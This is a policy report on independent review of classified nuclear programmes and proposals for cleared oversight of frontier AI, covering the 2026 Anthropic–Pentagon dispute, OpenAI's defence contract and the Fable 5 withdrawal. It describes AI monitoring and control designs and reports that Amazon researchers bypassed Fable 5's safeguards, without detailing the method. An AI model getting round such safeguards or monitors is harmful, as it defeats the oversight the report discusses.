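The Atomic Energy Act requires the Energy Department to give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, people and information the Board considers necessary. In May 2018 the department issued an order that let its own officials decide what the Board needed. The order also sharply limited the Board's contact with the contractors that run the sites, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuke Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at DOE Weapons Sites* (2018). At a public hearing that August, a senior official assured the Board that it would keep its access, but the Board was not convinced.

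Congress responded in the defence authorization act for 2020, which allowed the Secretary to deny a person access only if they lacked the right clearance or did not need the information for their duties. Congress also confirmed that the Board could see drafts and other internal deliberations, provided it did not publish them. The Board would have to report to Congress every six months on any requests the Secretary had denied.

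This seemed to work for several years. The department revised its order, and in 2022 the two agencies signed an agreement on access. The department denied no requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE green-lighted DNFSB access to nuclear sites in first half of 2022* (2022). As late as July 2025, DNFSB (2025) told Congress it had no denials to report for the previous six months.

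But the Board was running out of members. It needs at least three for a quorum, and it had not had all five members since before the pandemic, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). Joyce Connery, its former chair, retired in January 2025, which left two. Thomas Summers's term ended that October, leaving only Patricia Lee, Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reported. Lee was still the only member in July 2026, and her term ends in October 2027.

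The 2020 law contributed to this. It protected the Board's access but also stopped members from serving past the end of their terms in most cases, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). A president can therefore weaken the Board by nominating nobody. The Spokesman-Review reported in 2025 that after a year without a quorum the Board would be unable to issue formal recommendations.

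Before he left, Summers delegated some of his powers to senior officials, including the power to require reports, and the staff kept working. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) describes continuing reviews of the plutonium facility at Los Alamos. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons sites. During the government shutdown that began in October 2025, it sent most of its federal employees home while its contractors continued nuclear work. DNFSB (2026) later reported to the Energy Secretary on what its staff had seen during those weeks, when far fewer federal officials were overseeing the work.

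On 10 March 2026, two senior Energy Department officials, James McConnell and Greg Sosson, told the sites not to give the Board draft rules or internal deliberations, and to send any request that might exceed the Board's authority to headquarters for legal review. They argued that the Board is an adviser rather than a regulator, that its authority covers only "defense nuclear" facilities, and that its staff had sometimes asked for more than the law allows.

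DNFSB (2026) objected on 29 April that most of this repeated the claims Congress had rejected in 2020. The Board has the stronger case on access, because the law lets it decide what information it needs, and the same provision that excludes weapon safety from its oversight also gives it any information on weapons that its work requires. The department is right that the Board cannot give orders and does not oversee the safety of weapon designs. According to the Board, some career officials also argued that its lack of a quorum meant they did not have to answer certain requests.

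On 10 July, DNFSB (2026) told Congress that it faced the most significant access problems in its history. It listed eight explicit denials in six months and many requests that the department had not answered. NNSA had shut the Board out of a regular call in which NNSA's sites discuss safety problems. It had also withheld the schedules of certain plutonium experiments in Nevada, and the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles weapons. An official explained that the Pantex reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes".

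The Board also had to abandon a review of the electrical testers that workers at Pantex connect to weapons during assembly and repair. Its staff wanted to know whether a faulty tester could send stray current into a nuclear explosive, a danger closely related to the one that worried Sandia's engineers half a century earlier. The staff had requested 33 documents and met twice with experts from the sites. NNSA then stopped cooperating while it considered whether the subject was within the Board's jurisdiction.

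In the eight explanations in the Board's report, officials called the material internal, preliminary or outside the Board's remit. None of the explanations was that a reviewer lacked a clearance. At the Nevada site, officials gave the Board some reports but blacked out whatever they judged unrelated to defence nuclear facilities. The Board's staff could not check that judgement without seeing the blacked-out text.

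The Energy Secretary had not answered the Board's April letter by July, despite the Board's 30 May deadline. The department was also rewriting its safety rules. It announced changes to 46 directives in August and cancelled four others, according to a letter requesting an investigation by the department's inspector general, posted on the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) website. In late November, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

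The Board's record on the five points is uneven. The law gives it excellent access, but in 2026 it has much less in practice. It has a professional staff but almost no members, because the administration whose sites it reviews has not filled the seats. It can demand an answer but cannot penalize a failure to give one. Its right to publish has held up best, and nearly everything the public knows about the denials comes from the Board's letters.

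### JASON

JASON is a group of several dozen academic scientists, mostly physicists, that has studied secret technical questions for the government since 1960. Its members keep their university jobs and work together for several weeks each summer. Existing members choose new ones, so JASON has more control over its membership than the Drell panel or the Board.

JASON has much less control over its work because it depends on government agencies for contracts, and it has survived mainly by having more than one possible client. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended JASON's contract after the group refused to accept three members DARPA had chosen, but another Pentagon office took over. In 2019 the Pentagon dropped the group again, and the National Nuclear Security Administration stepped in to keep it going.

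JASON's advice can be inconvenient for its clients. In 2006 it reviewed the weapons laboratories' research on ageing plutonium cores and found that most types should last at least a century, which weakened the case for quickly building a large factory to replace them. The government published a short unclassified version of the review. But the client normally sets the question and decides whether to release the answer. JASON cannot open an inquiry that no agency wants or make an agency respond. A similar group could give a classified AI project good technical advice, but the project could avoid scrutiny by not asking for it.

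### Objections to cleared review

Critics worry that cleared reviewers will come to think like the people they review. The Drell panel illustrates the risk, since Foster had run Livermore, one of the laboratories that designed the weapons. The panel recommended more safety research at those laboratories and wanted to keep two competing design teams, which would have suited Livermore. Those recommendations may still have been right, and Foster did sign a report that criticised a new warhead and years of neglect. His experience probably helped him recognise a weak explanation. A panel can include such people if it also has members with no connection to the programme and someone outside the programme picks them.

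A government can weaken outside criticism by changing how reviewers are appointed. In 2026 the Energy Department changed how members are chosen for the citizens' board that advises it on cleaning up the Hanford nuclear site. Local groups used to nominate their own representatives, but under the new rules the White House would choose 20 members from 25 applicants, Cary reports in *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford*. The department called this modernization, while a group that represents Hanford workers called it a power grab. The Hanford board does not do classified work, so outsiders can see what happened to it. If an agency replaced the members of a secret panel, the public might never hear about it.

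There may also be too few experts. In 1990 the Drell panel warned that knowledge of nuclear weapons was concentrated in a few contractors and government laboratories. It wanted Congress to change the conflict-of-interest laws so that specialists could take temporary government posts and then return to their old jobs. The same names tended to recur; Drell belonged to JASON, which Townes had helped to found. A small board also suffers badly when its members quarrel. GAO notes that earlier assessments blamed a decline in the Board's effectiveness largely on dysfunctional relationships among its members. The agency has since fixed most of the problems those assessments identified.

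The objection that the public can't check what cleared reviewers find is harder to answer. Readers of the Drell report had to trust its authors about the classified section. One remedy is a second reviewer with the same access. In July 1991 Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, published his own assessment for Congress. *Nuclear warhead safety* (1991), in the journal Science & Global Security, printed his grade sheet on the safety of the American stockpile. Outsiders could then compare two sets of conclusions, although both came from the small community of weapons experts. The AEC's critics could do much more in 1972, because they could question its experts under oath and read its calculations.

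The agency under review may also control its reviewers' clearances. Oppenheimer lost his in 1954, while he was a government consultant and an opponent of the hydrogen bomb programme. The obvious protection is to have a different agency grant the clearances and to require a written reason for every refusal. Congress did part of this in 2020 when it limited the grounds for denying access and required the Board to report denials. But officials can still try to keep out a cleared reviewer by disputing that the reviewer needs the information. The Board's experience suggests that this tactic deserves at least as much attention as control over clearances.

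Cleared review can still be useful despite these objections, because the alternative in a classified programme is usually no outside review at all. Sandia's engineers worked for years without it, and even an imperfect panel got their warnings heard in Congress. Reviewers who publish little can also help if they find a dangerous mistake and the programme fixes it. The danger is that officials will cite a review body as proof of safety without really using it, as happened with NASA's safety panel before 2003.

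### A cleared review body for AI

If a government classified a frontier lab's work, a cleared review body would first need access to run and test every model, including unreleased ones and versions without safeguards. It could do this on the project's computers. It would not need its own copy of the weights, which would create another target for thieves. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident lacked this access to the main model involved.

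The reviewers would also need training records: the data, the tasks on which the developers rewarded the model, the model's recorded reasoning, and the results of failed runs. They should be able to search these records themselves instead of relying on a selection, which is all the Hugging Face investigators had at first. In a classified programme, nobody outside would know if the reviewers had seen only a favourable sample.

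Information about internal use may matter even more, because a government might never release its best models. Reviewers would have to know which agencies were using a model, what systems it could reach, and how much of the project's own research it was doing. They would also need a schedule of planned training runs and deployments. The Board's loss of the Nevada schedules shows that an agency can easily leave reviewers unable to plan, even if it doesn't bar them from any building.

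Reviewers should automatically receive complete incident logs, including near misses. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever the project's effective computing power has grown by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. The thresholds for reporting would be well below those for a pause, so leaders would have time to react. The teams would send these reports to the project's leadership and its internal audit and risk-monitoring teams. The outside reviewers should receive them at the same time, because otherwise the leadership could decide which problems the reviewers hear about.

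A law for such a body should avoid the wording the Energy Department has used against the Board. If reviewers had authority only over "military AI facilities", officials could move a worrying experiment to a commercial data centre and call it out of scope. Congress could instead cover every model above a certain level of ability, wherever it runs, and state that the reviewers decide what is relevant. It could also let members stay until the Senate confirms their successors, so an administration could not empty the body by letting their terms expire.

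Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government project to have a board whose decisions are binding. A review body without that power could still be more effective than the existing nuclear board if the project faced consequences for not responding to it. For example, the project might be unable to start its next large training run until it had answered the reviewers' latest findings in writing, though it could still reject them.

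The reviewers should write their own unclassified summary. An agency could remove specific secrets, but the reviewers should be able to tell readers whether the missing evidence affects their conclusions, as METR can at Anthropic. They could also publish how many requests the project refused and how long the rest took, and none of this would reveal how to build a model.

The hardest problem might be finding people to serve. The staff of METR and Redwood Research have the most relevant experience, but those organizations are small. Apollo Research is based in London, and the usual citizenship rule would exclude many of its employees. Former lab employees understand how the models are trained, but some hold shares whose value depends on the lab and would have to sell them before serving. University researchers have fewer financial conflicts but have rarely worked with the largest models. A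 good panel would probably combine people from all these groups with computer security specialists and a few veterans of nuclear or aviation safety, who know how operators avoid answering questions.

A government could begin clearing a group of evaluators now, through an agency that does not build or use the models. Background investigations can take many months, so if the government chose reviewers only after it took over the project, the project would go unexamined during its first and perhaps most chaotic period.

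## National-security partnerships of AI labs since 2024

Defence and intelligence agencies have used frontier labs' models since 2024, so some lab staff already hold security clearances. The labs signed agreements, which no law required, about who could use their models and for what. Much of this is public only because Anthropic refused one of the Pentagon's terms in early 2026 and then went to court over the consequences.

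### How the models entered classified systems

In one of the earliest arrangements, specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration began questioning Claude in a top-secret setting in April 2024 to find out whether it would reveal anything useful for building a nuclear weapon. They and Anthropic then developed a filter for dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. The specialists could not show Anthropic their secrets, so they gave it a list of warning signs that was safe to share. Anthropic tried the filter on invented conversations because it did not want to hand over its customers' real ones. It ran the filter itself and in August 2025 reported 96 percent accuracy in early tests.

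In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum directing defence and intelligence agencies to adopt the most capable AI models faster. A companion framework forbade some uses, such as removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. These limits applied to the agencies, and the labs could still add their own.

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million and made similar deals with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic already had a Top Secret facility clearance, which had taken 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security customers, since March.

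*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Claude Gov's safeguards differed from those of the commercial product. Anthropic trains both versions to behave as intended. In the commercial version, it also runs software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce this policy technically or directly see how the military used the model.

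Anthropic had thus given up most of its ability to learn from military use well before the dispute. It said that, outside the negotiations over the restrictions, it had "only ever received positive feedback" about Claude's performance from government customers. But a safety team needs fault reports like those Naval Reactors gets from its crews.

The Energy Department's laboratories have also partnered with AI companies. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national-security research. Congress gave the department $150 million through 2026 to build AI models with industry. The laboratories can offer companies decades of scientific data and simulations that few others could run.

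CSIS warns that these partnerships give hackers more ways in. A spy who only wanted commercial AI secrets might appear to be scouting nuclear systems, and the United States might then retaliate much more strongly than it would against ordinary theft. CSIS's recommendations all deal with cybersecurity, and none covers what a laboratory should do if the model misbehaves.

In early June 2026, reports suggested that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks, presumably for future offensive operations, according to The Cairo Review. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a security risk three months earlier. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) recounts that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, had called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May.

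| Arrangement | What the government received | Who kept control of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-risk tests, from 2024 | Secret testing of Claude and influence over a nuclear filter | Anthropic |
| National security memorandum, 2024 | A policy of adopting frontier models, with limits on its own agencies | Agencies set their own limits, and labs could add more |
| Defence contracts, 2025 | Models for military use, including Claude Gov | Anthropic trained Claude Gov and set contractual limits but could not see how the military used it |
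| National-laboratory partnerships | OpenAI models on a Los Alamos supercomputer | OpenAI trained the models; control after installation is unclear |
| NSA use of Mythos, reported in 2026 | Help in finding weaknesses in foreign networks | Unclear |

### The two uses Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording in every department contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

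Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in emails to Michael. Amodei thought Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He objected to surveillance partly because Congress and the courts had developed the existing law without AI in mind. He also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He said his proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

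The Pentagon held that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reports. If so, the restrictions would have had little effect on the department, but it objected to a supplier having the power to impose them.

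In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends this view for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He argues that the military faces operational uncertainty if the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over its lawful uses. A disagreement had already arisen over whether Anthropic's terms barred using Claude in an overseas operation. He adds that it is unreasonable to expect a commander to settle such a question with a company during a mission, and that voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive.

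Those are good reasons for the government to decide which operations to conduct, but weaker reasons to ignore a developer's judgement of whether its model works, because a lawful use can still be unsafe. Anthropic's staff had trained and tested Claude, so they knew things about its failures that no military lawyer could learn from the law. The Pentagon could have kept the final decision and still agreed to test Claude jointly before using it in an autonomous weapon. The surveillance question is harder to solve by testing, because officials would largely decide for themselves, in secret, what counted as lawful.

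Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the court's account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential rather than as a risk. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

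### The supply-chain designation in two courts

President Trump announced at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth said that defence contractors could no longer do business with the company, even on non-military work. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

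The Pentagon did not immediately treat Claude as dangerous after the designation. It kept negotiating with Anthropic, telling the company "we are very close here". It also kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war, according to CNBC reporting that Freedom Bunker cites.

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued. Her injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier, as long as it did so lawfully (Lin, 2026). In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military AI supplies during a war (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation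 Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after officials had already taken two of the three measures. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

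The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law it applied covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, while the law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude in this sense, even without bad intent, by training it not to perform certain tasks. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, saying that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

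The two courts described Anthropic's technical control differently. Lin treated the military usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system might fail when the military needed it. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory issue updates.

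Each court was partly right. Anthropic could not intervene in a running copy of Claude Gov, but it did shape each version before delivery. There was little evidence that this had caused trouble for the government. In the one incident Lin's ruling describes at length, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention received refusals because it was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested the agency was dissatisfied.

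If the Washington ruling stands, it could affect safety practice at every lab that sells to the Pentagon. Under the majority's reading, a supplier's reasons for changing what its product does are irrelevant. Alignment training deliberately changes what a model will do, so the Pentagon could in principle treat any built-in safeguard it disliked as manipulation. It would still have to find a significant security risk, and it has no reason to exclude a company whose safeguards it accepts. But a lab that wants military customers now has a reason to clear its safeguards with the Pentagon or leave them out. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage. She wrote that the majority's reading would force a contractor to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

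Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expected it to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

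The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In September, officials expected to move all classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Some of the frontier models the Pentagon is now deploying have been tuned for military use. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for its supply chain. He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those categories are much broader than the two uses in the court record, and it is unclear whether he meant the military terms or the commercial ones.

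### OpenAI's agreement of February 2026

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Trump announced his ban on Anthropic. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI rules out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company argues that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, and asked it to offer other labs the same terms.

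The contract nevertheless allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". It prohibits the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This prohibition is considerably weaker than OpenAI's summary, because it forbids only what other rules already forbid. The main Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract also cites, requires testing, review and appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but does not ban such weapons outright.

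The original surveillance clause barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a firmer prohibition on intentional domestic surveillance. It expressly covers personal data that the government buys from companies, which might otherwise have been a loophole. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. These changes are improvements, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for argument about information that a model collects by accident, which is much the same problem Amodei had raised.

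OpenAI says its contract would still hold the Pentagon to today's standards if the government later changed the law. The published clauses don't clearly establish that. A sentence about testing gives the date of the weapons directive, but the ban on autonomous weapons refers to law and policy in general. The outcome of a dispute might depend on parts of the contract that OpenAI hasn't published.

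The technical terms are more distinctive. The Pentagon can use the models only through the cloud, and OpenAI runs a "safety stack" of training and software checks meant to prevent prohibited uses. OpenAI keeps full discretion over this stack, can update its classifiers (programs that detect such uses), and says it will not supply models without safeguards. This gives OpenAI far more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, whose monitor could not intervene. OpenAI makes this comparison, without naming Anthropic, when it criticizes labs that reduced their safeguards for national-security customers and relied mainly on usage policies.

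OpenAI also argues that cloud access rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model running on the weapon. A drone that has to keep working after an enemy jams its radio does need an onboard model, but a weapon with a working data link could receive targets or instructions from a data centre. OpenAI's classifiers would then have to identify this use from the requests.

The third part of OpenAI's arrangement involves staff with security clearances. Engineers will help the government use the models, and safety and alignment researchers will be "in the loop". This could keep some expertise in classified work that would otherwise exclude it. OpenAI doesn't specify how many researchers there will be, which records they can read or whether they can suspend a use they think is dangerous. If there is a breach, the only remedy OpenAI mentions is that it could terminate the contract,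 which is much less targeted than the power to withhold a certificate under SUBSAFE.

Outsiders can verify very little of this. They can compare the published clauses with the laws, but they can't read the whole contract, check that every copy of the model runs in the cloud, see what the classifiers block, or learn whether a cleared researcher has objected to anything. An independent reviewer with a clearance could check the cloud-only rule fairly easily, because it concerns where the software runs, but would need much more access to find out whether anyone had used the model for domestic surveillance.

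Anthropic is the best-placed critic of these terms, since it had negotiated with the same officials. It said publicly that the contract language the Pentagon had offered would not protect its two restrictions. OpenAI replies that its agreement adds the cloud limit, the safety stack and its own experts, and explicitly excludes mass domestic surveillance. But much of OpenAI's case still depends on existing law, which Anthropic had argued doesn't deal adequately with what AI makes possible. OpenAI had to add the clause on purchased data within three days of reaching the deal, which suggests that the criticism was reasonable.

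The D.C. Circuit later counted Anthropic's influence over Claude's behaviour against the company, even though Anthropic could not update a deployed copy of Claude Gov by itself. OpenAI, by contrast, has openly kept the power to change the safeguards on a system the military is using. The Pentagon agreed to this in OpenAI's contract, but it could presumably object to OpenAI's influence in the same way if the company ever blocked something the Pentagon wanted.

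### Partial nationalization or ordinary procurement

People who describe this as partial, or soft, nationalization distinguish owning a lab from controlling it. The US government mainly wants control over uses that affect national security, such as cyber operations and weapons, and it can get that without taking over a company's whole business. It can press for access, vet employees, restrict customers or direct computing power, and add measures when a new danger appears. On this view, the line between regulating a lab and nationalizing it gradually disappears.

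The Cairo Review's staged path, from visibility to permission and then to classified work, is a version of this argument. It predicts that the labs will become like large arms manufacturers, which are privately owned but depend on government and work under clearances. It also predicts that if the military comes to rely on frontier models, the state will demand assured access and the right to override the developer. The Anthropic dispute fits that last prediction well, but the order of the stages is less accurate, since the labs were doing classified work before the government had any settled power to approve their releases.

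Government ownership of AI labs is still mostly at the discussion stage. In early June 2026, Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading labs, and his administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets the bill as contingency planning. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic sold shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The Pentagon's attempt to exclude the company had therefore not led to state ownership or kept private investors away.

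On the opposite reading, these are ordinary procurement contracts and not nationalization, because the companies can refuse the government's terms. Any large customer may insist on terms of use. The Pentagon wanted a product on certain terms, Anthropic declined, and the Pentagon went to a competitor. Anthropic kept its restrictions and control of its company. OpenAI got terms it considers acceptable and can leave if the Pentagon breaks them.

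The labs' agreements are better described as procurement, but that description doesn't fit the government's response to Anthropic's refusal. An ordinary customer who can't agree on terms stops buying. Hegseth also tried to stop defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all, and he had threatened to compel it to supply Claude. Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Lin struck down the broadest measures. The remaining designation covers the Pentagon's own systems and its contractors' defence work, so the dispute now looks more like procurement than it did in March, although the penalty is still unusually heavy. Anthropic could withstand it because it had plenty of other customers, but a smaller lab might have given in.

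The decisions that have moved to the government mostly concern military use. The Pentagon decides which operations involve AI and insists on deciding which lawful uses are acceptable, subject to any limits it has accepted by contract. It alone could observe much of what Claude Gov did. OpenAI's models run on a government machine at Los Alamos, so the government has physical custody of at least one copy. For now, the Pentagon can also bar its contractors from using a particular lab's models in defence work.

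The labs have kept the decisions that matter most to their overall safety practice. They hire the safety researchers, choose how to train their models, decide what to publish and can pause a training run. They also generally decide when to release a model to the public, although the temporary restriction on Fable 5 showed that they may not always be able to. If this is partial nationalization, it has so far gone furthest in classified military use, where the safety staff can see least. A lab can still terminate a contract, but doing so may not end the use immediately. The Pentagon was still relying on Claude in the Iran war after Amodei had refused its terms.

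## Classified testing and release decisions for AI models in 2026

The US government can influence what a lab releases without owning a stake in the lab or buying anything from it. In 2026 it began setting up classified tests for privately developed models, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and asked OpenAI to delay another.

### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued on 2 June 2026, deals with frontier models in one short section. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the classified benchmark and choose the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the president's science adviser. The order doesn't define the term further, so in effect it means any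 model the director places above a secret threshold.

The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model would not qualify on the grounds that it was unusually good at deceiving its developers or at helping someone make a biological weapon.

Under the executive order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can offer the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The release to trusted partners comes before public release, and the order doesn't limit how long that stage lasts. Many press reports instead describe the 30 days as a wait before public release. An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

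The order gives the NSA no power to demand an unreleased model. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that companies could not opt out of the agency's oversight, which is true only in the sense that the NSA must build its benchmark whether or not they cooperate. In late August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

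The order's promise not to authorize mandatory licensing covers only "this section", and another section preserves the powers departments already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards meant to keep customers from using the hacking skills of the underlying Mythos model. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstruct what happened next from interviews with more than half a dozen people on various sides.

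Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around the safeguards and thought it could help someone prepare a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about another matter, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every lab's frontier models.

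The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. Just after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring Anthropic to get government approval before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available abroad or to any foreign national. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, so the restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic also had no effective way to check its customers' nationality. By 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

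Lutnick signed the letter, but it is less clear who made the decision. Bessent had been leading the administration's response to Mythos. The NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials had approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also lists concern about Chinese access among the reported motives. The weakness in Fable may therefore have given officials an opportunity to do what some of them already wanted.

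The public saw very little evidence. Anthropic said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The company argued that the bypass was simple and that other available models could produce the same results. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. Comparing Fable with its competitors on the same requests could have largely settled the dispute, and the government could have published the result without the method.

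Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but many security experts say no one knows how to build these for any current model. In late June, Mythos returned on a limited basis after Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic had agreed to block some cybersecurity questions and pass them to a less capable model. The officials presumably settled for safeguards that were harder, but not impossible, to bypass.

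Acting quickly was defensible because Anthropic itself had repeatedly said that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards, and Amazon had found a way around those safeguards within days. But a 90-minute deadline left no time to check how serious the problem was. The legal basis was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, and that it might conflict with free-speech protection for computer code.

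The episode could also make people more reluctant to report problems. Amazon acted as a responsible tester should, and its partner lost its best products for almost three weeks. Other labs may now hesitate to give outsiders early access, and a tester who depends on a lab's goodwill may report a weakness only to the lab.

Soon afterwards the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released it in stages. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the voluntary programme had become an involuntary licensing system, and that even the administration didn't know what a company had to do to get a licence. The Center for American Progress, a think tank well to the left of the Foundation, likewise calls the arrangement voluntary in name only in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

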